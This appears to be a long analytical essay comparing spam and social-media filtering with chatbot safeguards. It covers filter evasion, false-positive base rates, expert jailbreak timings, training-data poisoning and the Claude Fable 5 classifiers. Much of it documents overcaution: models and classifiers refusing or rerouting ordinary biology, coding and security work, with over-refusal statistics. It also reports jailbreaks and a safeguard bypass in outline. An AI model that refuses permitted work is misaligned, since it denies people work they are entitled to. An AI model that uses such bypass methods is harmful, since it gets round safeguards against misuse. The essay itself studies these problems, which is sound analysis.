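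Authentication lets a provider attach a reputation to a domain. The owner of a domain that has sent wanted mail for years can lose a good reputation by sending spam, while a new domain has yet to earn one. But a spammer can abandon a ruined domain and buy another for a dollar.

Google and Yahoo began enforcing stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let recipients unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. That figure measures compliance with the authentication rules, and some of the senders who complied may well have been spammers.

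The limit on complaints comes closer to the definition of spam because it depends on whether recipients wanted the mail, regardless of what it said. A chatbot provider has no equivalent, because the user who gets a harmful answer asked for it and will not complain.

### Judging the sender's behaviour

Spammers can discard network addresses as easily as domains. *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, by Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, studied 33 million spam messages sent to about 115 domains in March 2007. On a typical day, about 10% of the sending addresses were new to the data. The paper therefore grouped addresses by the domains they sent mail to within a set period. Machines in a botnet often work through similar mailing lists, so a filter can recognize a new address by its familiar sending pattern. The method found many spammers before blocklists did, but the data could not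 show whether it reliably avoided flagging legitimate senders.

In *SNARE*, Syed, Feamster and colleagues tried to judge a sender from the first packet of data, before the server had received any text. Their classifier used the distance between sender and recipient, the time of day, and how many other mail senders had nearby network addresses. About 90% of clearly legitimate messages had travelled 2,200 miles or less, compared with a quarter of clear spam.

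The classifier identified spammers with about 93% accuracy and a false positive rate of about 7%. The researchers took the correct answers from a commercial reputation system, so these figures measure agreement with that system. A 7% false positive rate is far too high for blocking mail outright, and is about four times that of Sahami's word filter in its live test. Syed and colleagues suggest using their classifier as a first pass before other filters. Without those filters, a rule based partly on distance would most often wrongly block people who write to family or colleagues on another continent.

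Chatbot providers can look at accounts in the same way. By reading one person's conversations together, they may catch the requests split into parts that Glukhov and colleagues warned about.

This works only if accounts are hard to replace. In one experiment, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts for roughly $5,000, or four cents each. They used these accounts to build classifiers that recognized accounts registered in bulk, and worked with Twitter to find millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the new accounts they bought were suspended on arrival, but two weeks later this had fallen to 50%. The sellers did not raise their prices, but with half the accounts suspended, a buyer was now paying about eight cents for each working one.

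In a hypothetical example, a filter misses 1% of an attacker's attempts, and the provider closes an account after five blocked requests. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, and so about 20 accounts. At four cents each, the accounts cost 80 cents. If an identity check raised the price of a usable account to $50, they would cost $1,000, and the same filter would give much more protection. But the provider closes accounts only because the filter blocks requests, so cost and identity supplement filtering the text and don't replace it.

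Limiting how much each person may send is another way to make sending in bulk harder. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

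The cap doesn't affect people who submit only one or two papers a month, and co-authors can take turns submitting. If AI has enabled many more people to write one paper each, a per-person limit will do little to reduce the total. Submissions might have risen faster without the cap, so the October figure doesn't rule out an effect.

### Identity checks for chatbot users

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is an example of verified access, which means looser guardrails for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. It may therefore answer a request that Fable 5.2 refuses.

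Verification directly addresses the problem that Talos found. Anyone can claim permission in a prompt, but a false application for verification requires documents and leaves a record. Verification can also reduce false positives where they do the most harm, among people who work on dangerous subjects for good reasons.

Some of those people resent having to apply. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how a software engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found and fixed one before a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer could have applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, though Anthropic might still have said no. The engineer objected to handing over an identity card or passport, waiting several business days and giving up any exemption from having Anthropic store their data. The engineer finished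 the job with an open-weights model, which needed nobody's approval, and argued that criminals can do the same.

This is one angry user's account, and we can't tell from it how many applicants Anthropic accepts or how many attackers the programme deters. But the problems it describes are real. A delay of several days is serious for someone whose website is under attack, and storing a person's passport alongside their questions about security holes creates a valuable target for thieves.

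Students, volunteers who maintain free software and independent researchers may have good reasons for their questions but be unable to qualify because they have no organization to vouch for them. Applicants also have to explain their purpose, which the US government promised library users they would not have to do.

Knowing who sent the email doesn't help, either, if nobody will act on it. Word to the Wise reports regular unsolicited email from the office of India's prime minister, sent by the government's network department. The recipient knows who is responsible but can do nothing about it.

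The economic argument also applies less to people who are not trying to make money. Someone who sends abuse to a former partner earns nothing from it that could be cut off, though inconvenience may still discourage some of these people. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) analysed the leaked database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. Some of its customers presumably had a grudge and no plan to profit. After researchers and police disrupted the service's access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin, and customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to follow. Some may have gone to a competitor, but vDOS's records would not show that.

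Someone planning a poisoning may be willing to pay far more and wait far longer than a vDOS customer. An identity check could still discourage that person by giving investigators a name, but not if the person used a stolen passport or was an approved employee.

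## How fast people adapt to filters

Defenders can manage evasion only if they repair a filter about as fast as people learn to get around it. Security engineers who distrust filters have an argument that holds even if evasion is slow, as long as it eventually succeeds and costs the attacker less than they stand to gain. Researchers have measured how long evasion takes, or what it costs, in email, on social media and with language models, but never in quite the same way.

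### Disguised words in Hotmail's spam

Early filters classified messages by their words, so spammers disguised the words that filters looked for. They wrote ordinary letters as the numeric codes that web pages use for unusual characters, or broke up words with invisible formatting marks. The recipient's screen showed the words normally, but Hotmail handled too much mail to process the formatting of every message, so its filter didn't recognize them.

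*Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, by Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, describes the mail that Hotmail's volunteers labelled. Microsoft's engineers could use samples like these to count how often spammers used each trick. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used codes in place of ordinary letters. Honest senders almost never do this, so the codes were good evidence of spam. Spammers gave them up shortly after Microsoft and others began looking for them, and by 2004 the share of spam using them had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, the share with broken words rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could break a word in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

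Geoff Hulten gave a broader count in a talk, according to notes hosted by Apache, an open-source software organization. The average spam message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004, an increase of 30%. Spammers had lost one disguise but were using more disguises overall, presumably because filters were stopping their simpler messages.

Spam also changed for reasons that may have had nothing to do with filters. According to the same notes, the share of spam advertising Viagra and similar drugs doubled from 17% to 34%, while graphic pornography fell from 13% to 7%. A filter trained in 2003 would have become less accurate by 2004 even if no spammer had tried to evade it. Some of the advantage of training on fresh mail may therefore come from keeping up with what spammers sell.

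Deliberate evasion could be very quick. Some of Hotmail's new defences worked well when engineers tried them on years of saved mail, but spammers adapted within a week of the defences' release. Spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until one got through. Some kept checking those accounts during a large mailing and changed the message if it stopped arriving.

Image spam led to a longer exchange. Spammers put the advertisement in an image and surrounded it with harmless random text. At first the message only linked to an image on the web, which used little bandwidth because most recipients never opened the message and so never downloaded the image. Email providers blocked linked images, so spammers attached the image to every message. Providers then looked for identical images, so spammers made each copy slightly different, and some cut the image into pieces that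 appeared whole on the recipient's screen. Spammers kept getting through, but they now had to send an image to every recipient, including those who would never look at it.

Cormack's tests on old and new spam had hinted that spammers were only rotating through tricks. The rising number of tricks per message suggests that even the rotation was taking them more work.

### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

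In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of blogs that promoted extreme thinness. By May, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest had announced plans to limit such material. Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags (the labels users attach to posts so others can find them) and put warnings on other hashtags.

*Thyghgapp* (2016), by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech, examined 2.5 million Instagram posts made between 2011 and 2014 in communities that treat eating disorders as a way of life. The researchers took 17 tags that Instagram had restricted and looked for respellings, such as versions with a letter added or changed. They found an average of about 40 per tag, and the respellings became more complicated over time. To block them all, Instagram would have needed a list of nearly 700 entries instead of 17, and users could have kept inventing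 new respellings.

Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that participation and support for eating disorders were 15% to 30% higher in the groups that used the respelled tags. Posts in those groups also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community.

According to the full headline of that announcement, banning words also makes things worse, but the data can't prove this. People who bother to learn a new spelling are probably the most committed members, and they might have posted more material, and more disturbing material, even without a ban. The researchers had no similar unrestricted community for comparison. Newcomers are also less likely to stumble on a respelled tag.

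*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) offers some evidence in favor of moderation. It compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok and found that people expressed concerns and sought support in similar ways on all three. But platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter/X, had echo chambers that amplified encouragement of anorexia. The platforms differ in much besides their moderation, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter either, but it is a reason not to infer from the respellings that Instagram should have done nothing.

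*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some Instagram users eventually stopped using hashtags or any other wording that would tie their posts to eating-disorder communities. This leaves a text filter with very little to detect, but also makes it harder for members to find one another.

Chancellor's team suggested leaving the restricted tags searchable and showing links to help organizations on the results page. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms when people search. Users would then have less reason to invent new spellings, although the team had not tested these measures.

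### People who evade a filter that wrongly blocks them

TikTok users invented algospeak, substitute words meant to keep the platform's moderation software from restricting a video. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used it. One example is "le$bean" for "lesbian", a word few people would want a filter to block.

The interviewees tried to predict how the software would classify their videos, then chose substitutes that their intended audience could still recognize and search for. They described TikTok's moderation as inaccurate, apparently random and biased against marginalized groups, and saw algospeak as a way to get around its mistakes.

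Nineteen interviews can't show how much algospeak is harmless, and the interviewees could only guess why TikTok had restricted a particular video. But people with eating disorders described a similar experience in *Conformity of Mental Illness through Content Moderation* (2020), which draws on two years of observation and interviews. Moderation pressured them to present their illness in an acceptable way, and some resisted.

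Evasion is a poor measure of abuse because many people who evade a filter are trying to say something harmless. If engineers treat every substitute word as an attack and add it to a blocklist, they block many of these people again. Those people then have to invent another word, which the engineers may take as evidence of a more determined attacker. Chatbot companies could make the same mistake with users who reword a harmless request after a refusal.

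### Hours of expert work to get past an AI safeguard

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own experts look for universal jailbreaks in leading language models and records how long the search takes.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. On requests that could help someone misuse biology, an expert got past the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes by using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the newer model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI thinks a novice would need far longer. But its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, and the answers they obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

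Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the 2026 tests don't show the time continuing to rise at that rate. In the spring, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

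The next model, GPT-5.6, came out that summer. Penligent, a security company, reports from the model's system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the most favourable result so far. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks that gave broad access to forbidden help without making the model less capable, and none found one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacking software, and the company put fixes in place.

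| Model | Subject | What the testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model in AISI's comparison | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Newer model in AISI's comparison | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Hacking | Hours, for some jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Biology and hacking | Four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria |

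When testers fail to find a jailbreak, that shows only that finding one takes longer than they spent looking, and the private firms may be less skilled than AISI's experts. Still, Astra is probably harder to attack. It refused 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks seeking the most dangerous biological help, while GPT-5.6 refused 10.3%. Both models were tested without the separate classifiers that guard them in normal use.

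The comparison puts GPT-5.6 at a disadvantage because OpenAI built the test set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. The attacks are also fixed, so they can't adapt as live spammers did. In a second test, OpenAI used automated attackers that changed their approach after each answer, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models in July under identical conditions and found that the dollar cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for far less.

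At an assumed $500 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $3,500, well below FAR.AI's figure of $14,000. Both results can be right, because AISI attacked GPT-5.6 before its release, while OpenAI was still fixing weaknesses, and AISI's experts may know methods that FAR.AI did not try. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum only for the attacks FAR.AI tested, and someone else may know a cheaper attack.

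Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers get tools like this, the difficulty will depend more on computing power and on how many blocked attempts a company tolerates.

### Three explanations of speed

These figures aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's engineers measured how much spam used a trick, Chancellor's team measured what a community posted, and AISI timed how long a skilled professional took to first succeed. An expert may succeed long before most would-be abusers could. Comparing cases within one period is safer because fewer conditions change at once.

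People may adapt faster when they can quickly learn whether they have evaded a filter. Spammers could check a test account in minutes, and Instagram users saw at once that a search returned nothing. TikTok users often had to guess. They still evaded filters, but they may have avoided some words that TikTok never blocked.

Attackers usually see a refusal within seconds, so feedback can't explain the large differences between chatbot safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics, though the feedback was presumably about as fast in both cases. The firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though OpenAI told them which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users don't learn.

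Another explanation is how fast the defender retrains, but fast repair does more to stop the current attack than to delay the next one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. But AISI found others in each round, and spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's defences within a week even though Hotmail collected new labels every day.

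Suppose an expert needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak, and the company needs 24 hours to notice and fix it. If the expert starts again after every fix, a jailbreak works for 24 of every 31 hours, or 77% of the time. If better safeguards made the search take a week, a jailbreak would work for 24 of every 192 hours, or 12.5% of the time. The company could get the same result with its original safeguards if it took only one hour to notice and fix each jailbreak.

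Repair begins only when someone notices the evasion, which is easier for email providers. A spammer has to send huge numbers of messages to make money, so some will reach a trap address or a volunteer. But a person who wants one set of instructions from a chatbot can use a jailbreak once and tell nobody. The makers of open-weights models can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, and AISI's experts got past the safeguards on such models very quickly.

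Fast retraining also lets outsiders influence the filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) examined SpamBayes, a free filter that learned from its user's mail. An attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make it block so much wanted mail that it became useless. A narrower attack could block particular messages to a particular person. When 80% of all mail was spam, a large spammer could easily have sent 1% of the messages that a filter learned from.

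Nelson and colleagues proposed checking how each new message would change the filter before letting the filter learn from it. The check makes the filter safer but takes extra time. Anthropic's classifiers are less exposed to corrupted training data because they learn largely from examples the company generates, but the underlying language models learn from text written by strangers. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that corrupting such data may be easier than people had believed.

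The remaining explanation, the effort evasion takes, fits these comparisons best. The two disguises spammers used against Hotmail faced the same filter in the same year, and spammers got equally fast feedback on both. They dropped the letter codes, which engineers could recognize at once, and used more of the broken words, which came in too many forms for that. The difference between biology and other topics in Davies's talk has a similar cause. Companies have put far more work into blocking biological misuse, so the easy methods no longer work there. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and it attributes the differences in resistance mainly to the effort each company makes.

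Work on a filter stops more evasion when few honest people write anything that resembles it. Engineers could block letter codes without losing much wanted mail, and AISI thinks dangerous requests are easier to block in fields with fewer harmless uses. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system that OpenAI built for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of those involving dangerous biology and 80.6% of those involving dangerous hacking. A lower threshold would probably catch more of the hacking, but it would also flag more honest security testers.

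## How much harmless text is blocked, and whose

In April 1996 the profanity filter at AOL, a large American internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. Programmers still call this kind of false positive the Scunthorpe problem.

The filter searched for substrings, which are runs of consecutive letters anywhere in a text, even inside a word. Such a program compares a four-letter entry on its blocklist with letters one to four of "Scunthorpe", then with letters two to five, where it finds a match. This method lets one entry also catch plurals, compounds and words typed without spaces, but the program has no information about where words begin or what they mean.

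A filter that matched only whole words would have let Scunthorpe through, but it would have missed insults typed without spaces between words and still blocked harmless uses of words with two meanings. In 2006 a man in Manchester emailed the local council to object to a planning application, and a filter blocked the messages because they called a building an "erection". Three years earlier, a new spam filter at the House of Commons had blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which members were then debating. It also blocked emails in Welsh because it did not recognize the language.

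Mistakes like these repeatedly affect the same people. In 2004 Hotmail would not accept the surname of Craig Cockburn, a software specialist in Scotland, and at first suggested that he spell it with a zero in place of the "o", the sort of disguise spammers used. If a filter wrongly rejects one name in 10,000, most people will never notice, but the few with those names will be rejected every time.

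### Health pages behind school and library filters

Anecdotes can't show how common overblocking was, but the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organization, published a careful test in 2002, while the law on library filters was before the Supreme Court. Caroline Richardson and colleagues reported the results in the medical journal JAMA. They imitated a teenager running 24 searches for health information and six for pornography, and sorted the pages they found by content. They tested seven filters on these pages, each at two or three settings.

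| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 87% | 1.4% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% |
| Strictest | 91% | 24% |

Moving filters from their loosest to their strictest settings blocked four more of every 100 pornographic pages and about 23 more of every 100 health pages. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) concluded that filters could block pornography without much effect on health information, unless they were set to their most restrictive level. But even the loosest settings blocked about 10% of the health pages that came up in some searches on sexual topics, such as condoms, which is seven times the average. This affected teenagers who may have had nobody else to ask.

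The US Justice Department later commissioned a larger test to defend the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 law that would have made commercial pornography sites check visitors' ages. The department had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well, so it stood to gain if filters did badly. Philip Stark, a statistician, designed the experiments and analyzed the results. A team sorted more than 63,000 working web pages from search indexes and search results by content. The team then tested the filters on random samples that Stark drew from the clean pages, which had no nudity and no reference to sex. Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* gives the error rates for 15 filters or settings, including these four on pages from Google's index.

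| Filter and setting | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AOL, Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% |
| MSN, Teen | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| Norton, default | 60.2% | 1.4% |

AOL and Norton show the usual trade-off. AOL missed little pornography but blocked many clean pages, while Norton did the reverse. The trade-off does not explain the MSN filter's errors, because SafeEyes missed slightly less pornography than MSN and blocked less than a sixth as many clean pages. Some of the difference may come from what each company meant to block. A setting for teenagers might deliberately exclude pages about weapons or drugs, which the team would have counted as clean.

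Stark's figures also show the effect of the base rate on real pages. Adult pages made up 1.1% of the search indexes, where the AOL filter blocked 22 or 23 clean pages for every adult page. They made up 1.7% of the results of ordinary searches, where it blocked 7.6 clean pages for every adult page, and 14.1% of the results of the most popular searches, where it blocked about one. A vendor and a critic could both test this filter honestly and publish very different error figures because they sampled different pages.

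The judge in the case treated misses as the more serious error, partly because a parent could add a wrongly blocked site to the filter's allowlist. That is reasonable at home, where the person affected lives with someone who can correct the mistake, but library readers had to depend on someone else to correct it. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that fought the library law, cites the government's own expert, Cory Finnell, who examined the sites that filters had blocked in public libraries. Between 7% and 15% of them did not fit the vendors' own definitions of what to block. Finnell conceded that if every library installed filters, they would wrongly block millions of attempts to find information each year.

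### Dialect and toxicity labels

Classifiers avoided some of the crude errors of word lists, but they learned new ones from the people who labelled their training examples. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets used to train hate speech classifiers. They found that the labels and the resulting classifiers were biased against African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. One of the classifiers marked nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive.

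A word that is an insult in one dialect may be a greeting between friends in another. A labeller who doesn't know the dialect marks the greeting as offensive, and the classifier then learns to treat the dialect's vocabulary and spelling as signs of abuse. In an experiment, Sap and colleagues told some labellers a tweet's probable dialect or its author's likely race, and those labellers were less likely to call the tweet offensive.

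An ordinary accuracy test would miss much of this bias. If the labeller marked a friendly tweet as offensive and the classifier does the same, the test counts the block as correct. A classifier could therefore score perfectly and still block harmless tweets because of their dialect. Sap's team used a program to identify dialect, so the team's figures also contain some error, but the same pattern appeared among Twitter users who had stated their race.

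Platforms rarely say how often they remove harmless posts. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote on January 7, 2025, that the company had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals were mistakes. If it removed 1% of posts, that would be 0.1% to 0.2% of all posts, and for every million posts removed a day, 100,000 to 200,000 would have been wrongly judged to break a rule. Meta published the estimate while announcing looser rules, so it had a reason to emphasize its mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that the company would now catch less of the harmful material. Meta did not break the estimate down by language, dialect or subject, so readers cannot tell from it whose posts were wrongly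 removed.

### When nearly every block is a mistake

The base rate has an even larger effect on chatbots than it had on Stark's web pages. If b is the base rate, d the share of harmful texts that a filter catches and f the share of harmless texts that it blocks, then the share of its blocks that are correct is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter catches 95% of harmful texts and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10 million emails, 80% of them spam, and for 10 million chatbot requests, one in 100,000 of them harmful. Nobody knows the true share of chatbot requests that are harmful.

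| | Email | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unwanted texts | 8 million | 100 |
| Correct blocks | 7.6 million | 95 |
| False positives | 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 99.99% | About 2% |

For even half of the chatbot blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about one harmless request in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of the assumed false positive rate.

This filter interrupts about 53 harmless users for each harmful request it stops, so about 98% of its blocks are mistaken. It may still be worth having for the most dangerous subjects, but the company can't treat a block as evidence that a user is dangerous. The company should also find out how the mistaken blocks are distributed among users. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be blocked three or four times a year if the mistakes were spread evenly. If they all fell on 1% of users, each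 of them would be blocked about once a day, and a provider that closed accounts after five blocks would lock them out within a week.

### Harmless questions that sound harmful

In 2023, researchers began to test chatbots for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process. They added 200 unsafe questions with similar wording so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright. It seemed to react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence, much as AOL's filter had reacted to four letters within a longer word.

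OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, used language models to produce 80,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. The models that refused the most toxic requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a correlation close to 0.9. Developers at the time were mostly making their models stricter with all requests. Both tests use questions chosen to be difficult for models, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse in ordinary conversations. The first results from both tests also came from models that companies have since replaced.

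The larger complaints of 2026 were about separate classifiers, and about one model above all.

### Claude Fable 5 from launch to September

Anthropic deliberately blocked harmless requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It divided computer security requests into three groups: clearly harmful, such as building a software attack; ambiguous, such as finding security holes; and probably harmless. Anthropic set its classifiers to block the first two groups and some of the third. The blocked part of the third group is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger than at any previous launch.

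The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores a little too low. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway.

In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company found it hard to block less. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a question about such a toxin could come from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. The company estimated that a more precise classifier would take weeks or months to build, and it released the model without waiting for one. Programmers and office workers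 got the model sooner as a result, but people with harmless questions about biology were blocked.

*Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of a test by reporters at The Verge, says they tried some of those questions. Fable 5 would not describe a cell membrane or explain what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs work, though it sometimes answered "What is DNA?" Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that took over the blocked requests, answered nearly all of them in full, so someone who only wanted to know about hay fever lost very little.

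Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that security teams' sessions are not a representative sample. Suppose 2% of sessions were about biology or security, and all of those triggered a fallback, as did 2% of the rest. The total would be about 4%, which fits Anthropic's figure, yet people in those two fields would hardly ever get an answer from the model.

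Outside testers did find such a concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an AI newsletter article, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. Testers reported about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity.

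Vals AI also published scores that counted each refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. A company that looked only at the overall score would have concluded that its safeguards barely affected users.

Professionals complained that Fable 5's safeguards flagged work unrelated to weapons. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity, in a different programming language. The classifier immediately flagged the request, and Patro was given the option of sending it to Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had already helped Patro's laboratory with several such rewrites. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security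 staff, told CSO that the safeguards rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

The programmer Addy Osmani saw a request for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data downgraded to Opus. He thought the classifier had a reasonable aim but caught too much. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* includes a complaint involving a question about why few people had followed up a little-known AI paper from 2012. These reports come from people annoyed enough to write, so we can't use them to estimate how often harmless requests are affected. They fit the testers' finding that the blocks clustered in a few fields.

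On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. For almost three weeks, the suspension had the same effect on ordinary Fable 5 users as a filter that blocked every request.

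According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It therefore classed the bypass as a minor intrusion into the safety margin. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it reports that government testers also considered the safeguards extremely strong.

Even so, Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. If Anthropic's assessment of the bypass was right, programmers had more harmless requests flagged to prevent something attackers could already do with other models. The company may have had little choice, since the government had acted within days on a single reported bypass, a response that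 no false positive could have produced.

Harmless users waited longer for relief. On launch day an Anthropic manager, Dianne Penn, had told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline. On August 7 Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. To build the classifier, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new examples. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now usually get through.

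Anthropic had redrawn the rule and trained the classifier to make finer distinctions under it, rather than only changing the threshold. The company checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad purposes. It did not publish a miss rate, and it acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their work.

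Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's fuller statement, which applies the figure to users of its programming tool, Claude Code, and compares the new safeguards with the previous ones on Fable 5. Kelly calls this 60% fewer false positives, but an intervention can also be a correct block. The previous safeguards presumably included the stricter classifier from July, so some of the reduction may only have undone that month's increase.

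### What biologists still could not ask

LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on the day it came out. In 10,552 runs across the company's benchmarks, the model refused all of the longest tasks and nearly all of the drug-development and biosecurity tasks. It answered seven of the 100 tasks in one drug-development set.

Fable 5.1 almost always refused questions about how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist antibiotics, topics whose dangers are obvious. It also refused to interpret human genetic data, for example to explain how a person's variants might affect their response to a drug. But it never refused a task on zebrafish or mice, and it readily wrote the statistical code that a biologist would use on human data.

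Many of the refusals came after the model had begun work. On the biosecurity tests, most came almost instantly, which suggests that a classifier had blocked the request itself. On the other tests, most came later, typically after the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these later refusals, the model had opened a type of data file that biologists use for measurements of single cells. The data may have triggered a classifier, as files can on Anthropic's Opus models. A researcher can therefore word a request carefully and still lose a half-finished analysis because of what is in the file.

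The refusal rate also depended on the software around the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of tasks when LatchBio ran it through a program called Pi and 16.8% when LatchBio used Claude Code. Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended the model to refuse about three times as many of the same biology tasks in Pi, so at least part of the gap must be error.

### Accidents, margins and who bears them

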